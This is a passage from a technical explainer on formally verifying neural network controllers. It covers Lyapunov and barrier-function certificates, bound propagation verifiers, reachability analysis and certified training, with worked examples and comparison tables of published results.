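- at every state on the edge of B where V ≤ c₂, the velocity does not point out of the box.

If both hold, a trajectory that starts in the part of B where V ≤ c₂ never leaves it, and the same is true of the part where V ≤ c₁. Every trajectory that starts in the outer set enters the inner one in finite time.

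A trajectory can't leave the outer set, because V is decreasing on the level V = c₂ and the velocity does not point outward at the edge of the box. The same argument works for every level down to c₁. In the band, V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt), so the trajectory reaches the inner set within a time of ln(c₂/c₁)/κ. With c₁ = 0.01, c₂ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1 per second, this takes at most 46 seconds.

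The original 2025 version requires V̇ < 0 only at states where V is strictly above c₁. This is slightly too weak to guarantee arrival in finite time. For example, let V = x² and c₁ = 1, and suppose the closed loop is ẋ = 1 − x for x above 1. V decreases at every such state, but the trajectory approaches x = 1 without reaching it. Adding the rate κ, or also requiring V̇ < 0 where V = c₁, fixes this.

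The edge condition takes much less work to check than the decrease condition. A continuous trajectory cannot jump over the edge, so the verifier only has to examine the 2d faces of the d-dimensional box. Each face is a box with one coordinate fixed, and the condition on it involves one component of the velocity and no gradient.

For mechanical systems, the condition also limits where the certified set can touch the box. The rate of change of a cart's position is its velocity, so when the cart is at its upper position limit and moving outward, no controller can satisfy the condition at that instant. V therefore has to be above c₂ at those states.

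### What happens inside the inner set

The theorem proves that trajectories stay in the inner set, but not that they converge to x*. They could circle x* forever or settle at another point nearby. A separate linear analysis, like the one Serry and colleagues use in discrete time, could prove convergence if the region it covers contains the inner set.

The inner set may not be near the target, because the theorem allows V to be small away from x*. For example, the system ẋ = x − x³ converges to 1 from positive starting states and to −1 from negative ones. Suppose the target is 1, and let V = (x² − 1)². Then V̇ = −4x²V, and on the box from −2 to 2, both conditions hold with c₁ = 0.01, c₂ = 0.9 and a small κ. But V is also small around −1, so half of the certified states converge to −1 instead of the target. An engineer can rule this out by also proving that V is above c₁ everywhere outside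 a small box around the target.

Li and colleagues estimated the size of the inner set by sampling 50 million states. It took up less than 0.1 percent of the estimated ROA in every system, and only 0.003 percent for the cart-pole. Even that small share has the same volume as a ball of radius 0.24, because volume in four dimensions falls quickly as the radius shrinks.

In the six-dimensional systems, no sample landed in the inner set, but this is weak evidence about the set's width. The final box for the planar quadrotor has a volume of about 4.2 billion, or one sample for every 85 units of volume. A ball of radius 1 has a volume of 5.2, so samples spread evenly over the box would all miss it about 94 percent of the time.

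### Moving the levels during the search

Small violations often remain near the two ends of the band after training, so the engineer has to find levels c₁ and c₂ that exclude them. Instead of using bisection, Li and colleagues adjust both levels within a single run:

1. After bounding a batch of boxes, the program picks the unproved box with the worst bound and searches it for a counterexample.
2. If it finds one, it computes V there. If the value is closer to c₁, it raises c₁ to just above that value. Otherwise, it lowers c₂ to just below it.
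3. It splits the unproved boxes and continues.

The program does not have to recheck the boxes it has already proved, because every state in them either satisfies V̇ < 0 or lies outside the band. Narrowing the band changes neither V̇ nor V, so a state outside the band stays outside. Likewise, lowering c₂ can only relax the edge condition. The run succeeds when no boxes are left and fails if the two levels meet.

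In a continuous version of the runaway loop, for example, the plant is ẋ = x + u, with u = −2x clipped to lie between −1 and 1. For x above 0.5, the closed loop is ẋ = x − 1, so the state returns to 0 if it starts below 1 and grows without bound if it starts above 1. With V = x² and c₂ initially 2, a counterexample at x = 1.2, where V = 1.44, lowers c₂ to just below 1.44. With a safety margin of 0.01, a later counterexample at x = 1.004 lowers c₂ to 0.998. This is below the true limit of 1, so no counterexamples remain near the upper end of the band. If the program had already proved the box [0.6, 0.9] when c₂ was 2, that proof remains valid.

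The method can discard much of the region if a violation lies in the middle of the band. With levels of 0.01 and 0.99, a single counterexample at V = 0.45 raises c₁ to just above 0.45. The certificate then does not guarantee convergence below that level, even if the condition holds at almost every state there. The levels never move back, so the final band may also be smaller than the largest possible one.

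### What Li and colleagues proved and what they tested

Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. The strongest is a formal proof that the theorem's conditions hold, the second is a strong gradient search that finds no counterexample, and the weakest is a set of simulated trajectories that all converge. The table gives the average volume of the estimated ROA over five training runs. The column for earlier work gives the largest average volume from the discrete-time methods of Wu, Yang, Shi and their colleagues.

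| System | State coordinates | Earlier work | Li and colleagues | Evidence for the new region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20 | 58 | Proof |
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 | 303 | Proof |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | Proof |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | Proof |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 2 | 24 | 122 | Proof |
| Path tracking, weak steering | 2 | 15 | 74 | Proof |
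| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | Proof |
| PVTOL | 6 | 50 | 19,100 | Gradient search |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | Gradient search |
| Ducted fan | 6 | None | 43,100 | Gradient search |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | None | 1.2 billion | Simulated trajectories |

The paper's abstract reports regions up to 150,000 times larger than before. That figure comes from the planar quadrotor and compares a region that passed a gradient search with one that earlier work had formally verified in discrete time, so it is not a certified gain. The slides for the 2025 NeurIPS conference describe Li and colleagues' regions as "certifiable", although the paper clearly marks which systems they only tested.

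The largest proved gain is about 330 times, for the cart-pole, where the earlier method succeeded in only one of five runs. For two-dimensional systems, the proved gains range from 2.3 to 6 times.

Much of the gain on the quadrotor also comes from a larger box. The earlier methods trained on a fixed box with a volume of about 2,700, so even a controller that stabilized every state in it would have improved their result only 61-fold. Li and colleagues enlarge the box during training to include the states that converging trajectories pass through. This is an advantage of their training method, but the comparison does not show how the methods would perform on the same box.

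The proofs for the two-dimensional systems took 3 to 4 seconds each, while dReal, an older solver, took between two minutes and 11 hours. The cart-pole took 76,443 seconds, or about 21 hours. For the planar quadrotor, α,β-CROWN took 209,504 seconds, or about 58 hours, to check the thin band between V = 0.2 and V = 0.20001. This check proves that no trajectory leaves the set where V ≤ 0.2. It does not prove that trajectories inside the set converge, and it does not cover the rest of the claimed region, which extends to V = 0.89.

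The million simulated trajectories for the twelve-dimensional quadrotor all converged. If their starting states were sampled at random and the simulations were accurate, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about three in a million starting states in the region fail to converge. This is strong evidence about typical behavior, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular state converges.

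### Other continuous-time proofs in higher dimensions

Wei and colleagues have since used their bounds on higher derivatives to prove the decrease condition for a six-state planar quadrotor in about 506 seconds. Their proof also covers a small sideways wind disturbance. α,β-CROWN failed numerically on the same check. The proof excludes a ball of radius 0.12 around the equilibrium instead of a sublevel set. A trajectory may leave this ball, but it ends up in the smallest sublevel set that contains the ball and stays there.

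The proof covers a much smaller region than the one Li and colleagues tested. The whole box has a volume of about 1.5, while their estimated ROA has a volume of 6.6 million, although the two quadrotors differ in mass and thrust. The program can also report success once it has found the worst value of the condition to within a millionth, so a proof could still allow V to rise by up to a millionth per second.

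Another approach proves contraction without a Lyapunov function. Contraction means that any two trajectories in a region move closer together over time. The condition is a matrix inequality that involves derivatives of the closed loop and must hold at every state. The 2025 partitioning paper bounds the entries of the matrix over a box and builds a single constant matrix from the bounds. If this constant matrix's largest eigenvalue is low enough, the inequality holds throughout the box.

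*Learning certified neural network controllers using contraction and interval analysis* uses linear bound propagation to check a related condition at the 2ⁿ corners of a set of matrices, where n is the number of state coordinates. A ten-state quadrotor has 1,024 corners, which a graphics processor can check in parallel. The method learned a controller and verified a ten-dimensional contraction region in under ten minutes of training, not counting compilation time. The check covers a whole box at once, so it avoids the long search that the Lyapunov proofs need. A contraction region is not necessarily a region of attraction, because trajectories must also stay inside it.

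## Checking safety with barrier functions

A barrier function h proves safety if the safe set, where h ≥ 0, contains no state that the engineer has forbidden and h does not fall too quickly along any trajectory in that set. For a fixed controller in continuous time, the barrier inequality is

∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) + λh(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

where λ is a positive constant, the decay rate. The first term is the rate at which h changes, so the inequality prevents h from shrinking faster than e^(−λt). If h starts above zero, it stays above zero for all time. In discrete time the corresponding condition is h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − κ)h(x), which needs no gradient.

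The margin is the left-hand side of the inequality. At an equilibrium inside the safe set, h does not change but λh is positive, so the margin is positive. Unlike Lyapunov proofs, barrier proofs therefore do not stall at the equilibrium.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function has to meet a weaker condition. At every state in the safe set, at least one input within the motors' limits must satisfy the inequality. Most equations of motion are linear in the input, ẋ = a(x) + G(x)u, and the condition is then

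max over u of ∇h(x)·(a(x) + G(x)u) + λh(x) ≥ 0.

A proof of this shows that the plant can be kept safe, but not that a particular controller keeps it safe. Engineers add a safety filter, which replaces the controller's input at each instant with the closest input that satisfies the inequality. In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023) used such a filter while a simulated robot learned by trial and error to reach a goal. Several training runs hit obstacles without the filter and none did with it, although the robot's final reward was lower with the filter. They report no completed proof for that barrier, so the collision-free runs are only test evidence of safety.

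The maximum over u is easy to find if each input has its own lower and upper limit. The expression is linear in u, so the sign of each coefficient in ∇h(x)·G(x) decides which limit the corresponding input takes, as in the last step of a backward pass. The best input is therefore at a corner of the box of allowed inputs. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* and use the sign rule to avoid trying every corner (16 for a drone with four rotors).

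The best corner can change from one state to the next. Hu and colleagues use a single corner for a whole box of states and choose again after each split. This is sound because any allowed input gives a lower bound on the maximum.

The plant of the continuous runaway loop, ẋ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, shows how the condition works. Take λ = 1 and h = 0.81 − x², whose safe set is |x| ≤ 0.9. The best input pushes toward 0 at full strength, which gives a margin of

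−2|x|(|x| − 1) + 0.81 − x² = 0.81 + 2|x| − 3x².

This is smallest at |x| = 0.9, where it equals 0.18, so h is a valid control barrier function. With h = 1.21 − x², the safe set is |x| ≤ 1.1, and the margin at its edge is 1.21 + 2.2 − 3.63 = −0.22. The margin is negative because the plant moves the state outward at a rate of 1.1 there, and the actuator can push back at a rate of only 1. A different λ would not help, because λ multiplies h, which is zero at the edge.

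A poor controller can fail even when the control barrier function is valid. With u = −0.5x and h = 0.81 − x², the margin is 0.81 − 2x², which is negative for |x| above about 0.64. A safety filter would override the controller only in that range. At x = 0.9, for example, it would change the input from −0.45 to −0.9, which is just enough to stop the state.

### Why the gradient must not vanish on the boundary

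Some methods check the inequality only on the boundary of the safe set, where h = 0. Nagumo's theorem justifies this because no trajectory can leave the set if the velocity never points out of it at the boundary. But the check gets the outward direction only from the gradient of h. If the gradient is zero at a boundary state, the rate of change of h is zero for every input, so the check passes automatically.

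For example, cubing the invalid barrier gives h = (1.21 − x²)³. The safe set is still |x| ≤ 1.1, but the gradient is now zero at both ends, so the boundary check passes even though the actuator is still too weak. A check over the whole safe set would find the error, since the margin at x = 1.05 is about −0.0024, but a verifier that allows a tolerance could miss such a small violation.

Wang and colleagues state the gradient condition but do not check it. They argue that in a tanh network the gradient vanishes only if the weights are zero or the contributions of different neurons cancel exactly, which almost never happens. But exact cancellation is common, because the gradient is zero wherever h has a maximum inside the safe set. It is unlikely on the boundary, where h would have to be zero at the same state. A verifier can rule this out by proving that the margin on the boundary is strictly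 positive, because the margin there is the gradient times the velocity and would be zero if the gradient were zero.

### Bounding a neural barrier

When h is a neural network, the verifier adds the gradient of h to the computation graph, as it does for a continuous-time Lyapunov function. Li and colleagues note in their tutorial that switching α,β-CROWN from one property to another usually requires changing only a few lines of code. Other researchers have built verifiers specifically for barrier functions. These verifiers differ mainly in how they bound the product of the gradient and the velocity.

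Wang and colleagues compute separate ranges for h, its gradient and the velocity over each box, then combine the worst values as if the three were independent. They suggest getting the velocity range from Taylor expansions or sampling, but only the expansions can give a guaranteed range. If the margin's lower bound is negative, the program splits the box.

Their program runs this check during training. After every 20 passes through the training data, the verifier splits the unproved boxes down to a minimum size and adds the centers of those still unproved to the data. Some of these boxes may contain no violation, because the bounds are loose, but the extra points still direct training to where the proof fails. For a pendulum and a network of 36 tanh neurons, the process took 1,214 seconds, with about 16 seconds per check. With an exact solver instead of the bounds, training reached its limit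 of 100 rounds after 5,312 seconds without a proof.

As in interval arithmetic, treating the ranges as independent can make a proof fail even when the condition holds. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1, the gradient lies between 1 and 2, the velocity is 1 − x, and λh is x − 0.5. The product of gradient and velocity is at least 0 and λh is at least −0.5, so the independent ranges give a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin. But because the gradient is at least 1, the product is at least 1 − x, and adding x − 0.5 shows that the margin is at least 0.5 at every state.

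Hu and colleagues keep x in the formula in this way for ReLU barriers. The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, so the bounds on the gradient are constants over the box. Multiplying these constants by linear bounds on the velocity gives a function that a small ReLU network can represent, and ordinary bound propagation can handle it. They tested the method on boxes covering the boundary, with the same splitting limit as for Wang and colleagues' method. For a car with three state coordinates, the share of boxes proved at a decay rate of 0.1 rose from 62 to 70 percent. For a six-state quadrotor, it rose from 31 to 35 percent.

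A trajectory could leave through any unproved box, so these percentages are not partial guarantees of safety. Without the limit on splitting, both methods proved every boundary box for the car. The simpler interval method was sometimes faster on the largest network, where each symbolic bound takes longer to compute.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) extend linear bounds to other activation functions in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. The slope of a tanh neuron varies with x, so the gradient needs linear bounds too. Their program builds these layer by layer, using McCormick planes to bound the products of slopes. It replaces the plant with a first-order Taylor expansion plus a guaranteed range for the error, then uses McCormick planes to bound the product of the gradient and the velocity. States where h is negative are exempt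 from the inequality, just as states with V ≥ ρ are in a Lyapunov proof.

The program divides the states into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) instead of boxes. The barrier inequality relates several coordinates, and splitting a simplex at its longest edge can fit these relationships better than splitting a box along one coordinate. A linear bound also takes its extreme values at the corners, and a simplex in n dimensions has only n + 1 corners. The program can also refute a barrier by finding a state where h is certainly non-negative and the margin is certainly negative.

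| Verifier | Barrier network | State coordinates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One layer of 36 tanh neurons | 2 | Proved, about 16 s per check |
| Hu and colleagues | ReLU layers of 16, 64 and 16 | 3 | 70–73% of boundary boxes |
| Hu and colleagues | ReLU layers of 16, 64 and 16 | 4 | 39–40% of boundary boxes |
| Hu and colleagues | ReLU layers of 16, 64 and 16 | 6 | 34–38% of boundary boxes |
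| Vertovec and colleagues | Two tanh layers of 64 | 2 or 3 | Proved in 1.7 to 25 s |
| Vertovec and colleagues | Tanh layers of 128, 256 and 128 | 2 or 3 | Proved in 145 s |

The ranges for Hu and colleagues cover three decay rates. The systems in the last two rows have no control input, so dReal could attempt the same proofs. It took 635 and 1,820 seconds on two of the four problems and timed out on the others. Vertovec and colleagues also proved two barriers for plants with a control input, in 5.9 and 2,147 seconds. The slower proof involved checking 3 million simplices and was presumably for the cart-pole, which has four state coordinates.

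Their formula contains no condition at the outer edge of the region they search. If the safe set reaches that edge, a trajectory could cross it into states the program never checked. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem for the pendulum by surrounding the allowed states with a strip of forbidden ones, where h must be negative.

In *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tightened the gradient bounds by using the known shape of activation functions such as tanh. They report success rates of up to 100 percent in tests on a pendulum, a car and a planar quadrotor.

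### Exact checking of ReLU barriers

Like a ReLU Lyapunov function, a ReLU barrier has a constant gradient within each of its linear regions. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues) uses this to give safety conditions that do not relax the network. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) makes the check much faster by listing only the regions that the boundary h = 0 passes through.

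SEEV finds the first such region by moving along a line from a safe state to an unsafe one, since h must be zero somewhere between them. It then switches one neuron at a time on or off and solves a small linear program to test whether the resulting region exists and touches the boundary. Repeating this from each new region traces the connected boundary. In each region it finds, SEEV checks that no forbidden state lies inside the safe set and that some allowed input prevents h from falling. It tries quick sufficient tests first and calls an exact solver only if they fail.

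The kinks where regions meet need a separate check, because an input that works for one region may not work for its neighbor. Let h be the smaller of x₁ and x₂, so that the safe set is the quadrant where both are non-negative, and let the plant be

ẋ₁ = u − 0.5, ẋ₂ = −u − 0.5, with |u| ≤ 1.

On the edge x₁ = 0, the input u = 1 keeps the state inside the quadrant x₁, x₂ ≥ 0, and on the edge x₂ = 0, the input u = −1 does. At the corner where the edges meet, no single input keeps the state from crossing either edge. The quadrant isn't safe, because x₁ + x₂ falls at a rate of 1 whatever the controller does, so the state eventually leaves.

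The number of boundary regions largely determines the running time, so SEEV also adds a term to the training loss that makes neighboring boundary states more likely to activate the same neurons. For a six-state spacecraft and a network with four layers of eight neurons, the term reduced the number of regions from 6,371 to 627 without shrinking the safe set.

| System | State coordinates | ReLU layers | Boundary regions | SEEV | Earlier exact method |
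|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux (a polynomial test system) | 2 | 2 of 512 | 15 | 3.3 s | 631 s |
| Aircraft avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 4 of 16 | 136 | 0.65 s | 36.7 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 4 of 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 s | 298.7 s |
| High-order test system | 8 | 4 of 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 s | Over 3 h |

The eight-state proof took less time than the six-state one, so the number of states alone is a poor predictor of difficulty. These times can't be compared directly with those for Lyapunov proofs, which must cover a region's interior as well as its boundary. If the plant's equations are linear, the check on a region can reduce to a linear program. In 2024 the team still listed exact verification of barriers with other activation functions as an open problem.

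### Random disturbances

If a random disturbance can be arbitrarily large, no bounded set is safe with certainty. A stochastic barrier function proves an upper limit on the probability of reaching a bad state instead. In discrete time, one common version uses a function b that is never negative and satisfies

- b(x) ≥ 1 at every bad state;
- b(x) ≤ η at every starting state;
- the expected value of b one step later is at most b(x) + c, from every state that is not bad.

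The probability of reaching a bad state within N steps is then at most η + cN. If we stop each trajectory when it first reaches a bad state, the expected value of b after N steps is at most η + cN. This expected value is at least the probability that a trajectory has stopped, because b is at least 1 on every stopped trajectory.

With a normally distributed disturbance w of standard deviation 0.1, the halving loop becomes x⁺ = 0.5x + w. Trajectories start with |x| ≤ 0.2, and states with |x| ≥ 1 are unsafe. For b = x², the expected next value is 0.25x² + 0.01, so η = 0.04 and c = 0.01, and the probability of failure within ten steps is at most 14 percent. For b = x⁴, η = 0.0016 and c = 0.00036, which lowers the bound to about 0.5 percent. Both bounds are valid for the same system, so a high bound may only mean that b was a poor choice.

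The limit grows with the number of steps unless c is zero, in which case it holds for all future time. Here c cannot be zero for either function, because the disturbance raises the average value of b when the state is 0.

Bound propagation works for these conditions too, although the verifier also has to bound an expected value. Wang and colleagues built their splitting scheme on an earlier method by Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, which divides the states into boxes and checks a discrete-time stochastic barrier on each.

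### Reachability over a finite horizon

Reachability analysis can prove safety without a barrier function by following every possible trajectory for a fixed number of steps. It suits tasks that end, such as docking or landing, and it can also prove that the system reaches a goal. The proof doesn't cover later steps unless all the states reachable at the last step lie inside the starting set. In that case, the same argument applies again and safety holds indefinitely.

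Errors can grow quickly from step to step. If the program stores the reachable states as a box, a square that turns by 45 degrees needs a new box 1.41 times as wide. After eight such steps, the box is 16 times as wide as the original, even if the true set has not grown.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces this error by joining all the time steps into one computation graph. Its program, CLIPPER, first computes a box for every step. If the boxes are too loose to prove the property, it propagates linear functions of the starting state across the steps, which preserves the dependencies lost by using a separate box for each step. It can then split neurons in the controller or the range of a state at any step, not only at the start.

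CLIPPER was tested on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. Four have false properties, and for these only reachable sets were computed. The table shows CLIPPER's results on the other eight next to those of CORA, the strongest rival in the comparison.

| Problem | State coordinates | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Oscillator with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
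| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | No proof |
| Navigation, first problem | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation, second problem | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof |

CLIPPER was slower on the unicycle and navigation problems, probably because their motion rotates the reachable set. CORA stores such sets as zonotopes, which can rotate with the motion, while CLIPPER outputs boxes. The proofs cover a discrete-time approximation that moves the state in a straight line during each step, so they do not directly cover the original continuous-time equations.

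### Staying inside a proved control envelope

For some plants, engineers have already proved which actions are safe. A control envelope is a rule that gives the allowed actions in each state, often many. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses envelopes to prove that a neural network is safe for unlimited time without following any trajectories.

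The main example is a car approaching another car ahead of it that moves at constant speed. Suppose the gap is closing at 10 meters per second, the brakes can reduce this closing speed by 5 meters per second every second, and the controller acts once a second. Braking to the speed of the car ahead uses up 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 meters of the gap. Coasting for one second before braking uses up another 10. A safe envelope can therefore allow coasting at this speed only if the gap is more than 20 meters, but it always allows full braking.

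The proof has two parts. In the first, a person uses a theorem prover to show that any controller that stays in the envelope avoids a collision, however long the trip lasts. This part uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. It also supplies an invariant, a set of states that the car never leaves while the controller stays in the envelope. In the second part, a program derives a formula for the allowed actions, and a verifier proves that the network's output satisfies it at every state in the invariant. The verifier does not need to analyze the car's motion, because the first part covers it.

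The formula usually contains products such as the square of the speed, which standard network verifiers do not accept. Teuber and colleagues break it into simpler linear problems and use exact reasoning where the linear approximation leaves a possible counterexample. On an airborne collision-avoidance benchmark, they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and mapped the counterexample regions in others. The reachability tools in their comparison could not guarantee safety for unlimited time because of approximation errors.

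A control barrier function also defines an envelope, the set of inputs that satisfy its inequality at each state. Proving the inequality for a fixed controller shows that the network always chooses from this envelope, so the system needs no safety filter at runtime. The method of Teuber and colleagues can use envelopes from any source, but each one needs a proof that it is safe for the plant.

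## Training controllers that a verifier can certify

A controller can take days to verify even if gradient searches find no counterexamples. Ordinary training removes violations at individual states, while verification requires tight bounds over whole boxes of states. Two controllers that behave equally well at every state can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to certify. To make certification easier, researchers penalize networks that are hard to bound or train directly on the verifier's bounds.

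### Why the absence of counterexamples is not enough

Suppose the controller of the halving loop has an adjustable strength k, so that u = −k·ReLU(x) + k·ReLU(−x) and x⁺ = (1 − 0.5k)x. The original loop has k = 1. With V = x² and κ = 0.1,

F = ((1 − 0.5k)² − 0.9)x².

At k = 0.05, F is about 0.051x², so x = 1 is a counterexample. Training on that state raises k until the violation disappears, at about k = 0.1026, and then stops because the loss is zero. If it stops at k = 0.103, F is about −0.00035x², so the certificate is valid but has almost no margin.

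The upper bound from the backward pass still exceeds the true maximum of F on a box [l, u] by 0.225(u − l)², whatever the value of k. A box therefore passes only if its width is at most about 4 percent of its distance from 0. The verifier has to split [0.5, 1] into 26 boxes, whereas the original loop passes on the whole interval without splitting.

Large weights that cancel each other cause a different problem. On [−1, 1], the controller

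u = −10·ReLU(x) + 10·ReLU(−x) + 9·ReLU(x + 2) − 18

equals −x at every state, so no test on that interval can distinguish it from the original. For the original controller, linear bounds with the best slopes limit the next state to 0.5, which is exact. For this one they give 2.5, because the weights of 10 magnify the relaxation errors of the first two neurons. A cut at x = 0 removes the error here. A trained network can have dozens of such kinks in different places, and the verifier may have to cut around many of them.

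### Counterexample-guided training

Most earlier methods alternate between finding violations and training on them. The usual name is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). Yang and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. Sample points on the edge of the box B and move them along the edge toward lower V. Set ρ to the lowest value found, multiplied by a factor above 1 so that the certified region can press against the edge.
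2. Sample states throughout B and move each by gradient steps toward a larger violation.
3. Add these states to the training set, which also keeps the states from earlier rounds.
4. Adjust the controller and V by gradient descent to reduce the loss on the whole set.

The violation at a state x is the smaller of two numbers, or zero if the smaller is negative. The first is ρ − V(x), which is positive only inside the region to be certified, so states outside the region add nothing to the loss. The second is the positive part of F plus a multiple of the distance by which the next state overshoots the box. Yang and colleagues start with a small box and enlarge it during training.

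Earlier methods often ran an exact solver in step 2. *PolarNet* (2026), which proposes a network with a single minimum for use as V, describes gradient search as an approximate alternative that makes training more efficient. Yang and colleagues found gradient search was enough to guide training, so they ran the verifier only afterward.

An exact verifier inside the training loop still has advantages. Yarbrough and colleagues use theirs to collect counterexamples from across the region, while some earlier methods found one per round. Every counterexample is a real violation, whereas a method that trains on boxes with inconclusive bounds may add states that already satisfy the condition. Training can also stop as soon as the verifier confirms that the condition holds, which a gradient search cannot do.

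The loss needs a term that enlarges the region. Yang and colleagues choose states they want the region to contain and penalize each one by the amount by which V/ρ exceeds 1. They take the first of these states from a level set of the Lyapunov function of a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller designed for the plant's linear approximation. Later they sample states just outside the current region. Irregularly scattered states could pull the region in conflicting directions and make the decrease condition harder to satisfy.

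### Penalties and network designs that tighten the bounds

Yang and colleagues also add a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights and biases. This sum is 4 for the original halving controller and 52 for the version with canceling weights, so the penalty favors the original, which is easier to bound. Both functions are equally steep, but smaller weights let relaxation errors grow less from layer to layer. The penalty is indirect because training still doesn't compute the bounds that the proof will use.

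A network's design can guarantee some of these properties. Wei and colleagues limit how much each layer can amplify a change, which gives them the derivative bounds that their verifier needs. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* uses designs that make V positive away from the equilibrium, which leaves fewer conditions to verify. Its procedure can then certify a region larger than the original training box without retraining. A restricted design may rule out some useful functions that a penalty would only discourage.

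### The starting controller and Zubov's equation

Counterexample-guided training works best when the initial controller is already close to correct. If it starts far from a solution, fixing one violation tends to create others, and counterexamples accumulate faster than training can eliminate them. Li and colleagues (2025) say that earlier methods therefore depend on carefully tuned starting controllers from LQR or reinforcement learning. This makes the methods hard to apply to a new system without expert knowledge.

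Their alternative adds a training stage based on a theorem by Vladimir Zubov. Let W be zero at the equilibrium, between 0 and 1 at every other state in a set A, and approach 1 toward the edge of A. If W also satisfies

∇W(x)·f(x, π(x)) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is positive away from the equilibrium, then A is exactly the ROA. An ordinary Lyapunov function proves only that some set lies inside it.

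For example, the closed loop ẋ = −x + x³ returns to 0 from any state between −1 and 1 and grows without bound from any state below −1 or above 1. With W = x², the left-hand side of Zubov's equation is 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²), so W satisfies the equation with Ψ = 2x². W equals 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, the true edges of the region of attraction.

Li and colleagues choose a version of the equation with the solution

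W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where a and p are positive constants and the equilibrium is at 0. The integral adds up the state's distance from the equilibrium, raised to the power p, over the whole trajectory. If the trajectory never converges, the integral is infinite and W is 1. Simulating every trajectory to its end would take too long, so the training simulates a short stretch, sometimes only 0.01 seconds. For the rest of the integral, it uses the network's current estimate at the state reached.

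The estimate of W also guides the choice of training states. Gradient steps move one batch into the estimated ROA and another toward states where the network's output is close to 1. Training needs states both inside and outside the region, because outside states alone could shrink it to nothing and inside states alone give no information about how to enlarge it. Random sampling does not provide this mix in higher dimensions. The final region for the cart-pole fills less than 1 percent of its box, so nearly all random samples would fall outside.

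The box also grows during training, out to the farthest states that converging trajectories visit in simulation. In one cart-pole example, the position limit grew from 0.4 to 4.8 meters. A second stage removes the remaining violations with counterexample-guided training. Extra penalties hold V near its earlier values at the equilibrium and at the edge of the box, so that this stage doesn't reshape the whole region.

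Li and colleagues tested the parts of the training method separately on the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor. With random sampling instead of guided sampling, no run produced a controller that passed even the trajectory test. Counterexample-guided training alone also failed in every run. With both stages, every run passed the gradient search, and the verifier also certified the controller in every cart-pole run.

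These failures show how much the method depends on its starting point, but not that counterexample-guided training generally fails on the quadrotor. In the same paper, Yang and colleagues' method succeeded on the quadrotor in all five runs from its usual starting controller. The two-stage method is also slow. Training for the planar quadrotor took 4.9 hours on average, more than two thirds of it in the second stage.

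### Training on the verified bounds

Shi and colleagues, in work published in its final form in June 2026, train on the bounds themselves. Researchers had previously used this method, called certified training, mainly to protect classifiers against small changes in their inputs. The program computes a linear bound from the network's weights by ordinary arithmetic, so it can also calculate how the bound changes with each weight and adjust the weights to lower it.

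For the halving loop with k = 0.103, the bound on F over [0.5, 1] is about 0.056, although F is negative at every state in the box. Training on states would stop at this k. Training on the bound keeps raising k until the whole box passes, at about 0.357. If the program first splits the box at 0.75, both halves pass at a k of about 0.163. Splitting allows a weaker controller but requires checking more boxes.

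The training set consists of boxes that together cover the region of interest. Let G(x) be the single number into which Shi and colleagues combine all the stability conditions, which hold when G(x) ≤ 0. Each box contributes

ReLU(Ḡ + ε) + λ·ReLU(Ĝ + ε)

to the loss, where Ḡ is the verified upper bound on G over the box and Ĝ is the largest value that a gradient search finds there. The margin ε is 0.0001, so the loss reaches zero only when the condition holds with a little room to spare. The weight λ is also 0.0001. The search term removes obvious counterexamples early, which leaves the bound term to make the result provable.

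A bound over the whole region would be too loose to guide training, and a fine uniform grid would waste boxes where the condition is easy to prove. The program therefore starts from a coarse grid and splits boxes as it trains:

1. Compute the bounds for a batch of boxes and adjust the networks to reduce the loss.
2. After each pass through the training set, find the boxes whose bound is still positive.
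3. For each of these, try a cut across every coordinate and keep the one that gives the two halves the lowest total loss.
4. Replace the box with its halves and continue.

Trying every cut takes more work than the verifier's slope rule, but it measures the actual improvement from each one. The weights keep changing during training, so a box that passed earlier may fail later and need another split. For the planar quadrotor, the set grew from 46,336 boxes to about 29 million.

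The final partition then goes to α,β-CROWN, which would otherwise start from the whole region and might split it differently. Across the nine test settings, 94.0 to 99.9993 percent of the boxes passed without further splitting. The proof is sound as long as the boxes cover the region and the verifier checks them with the final weights. If verification fails, the engineer can continue training.

### Keeping the region from collapsing

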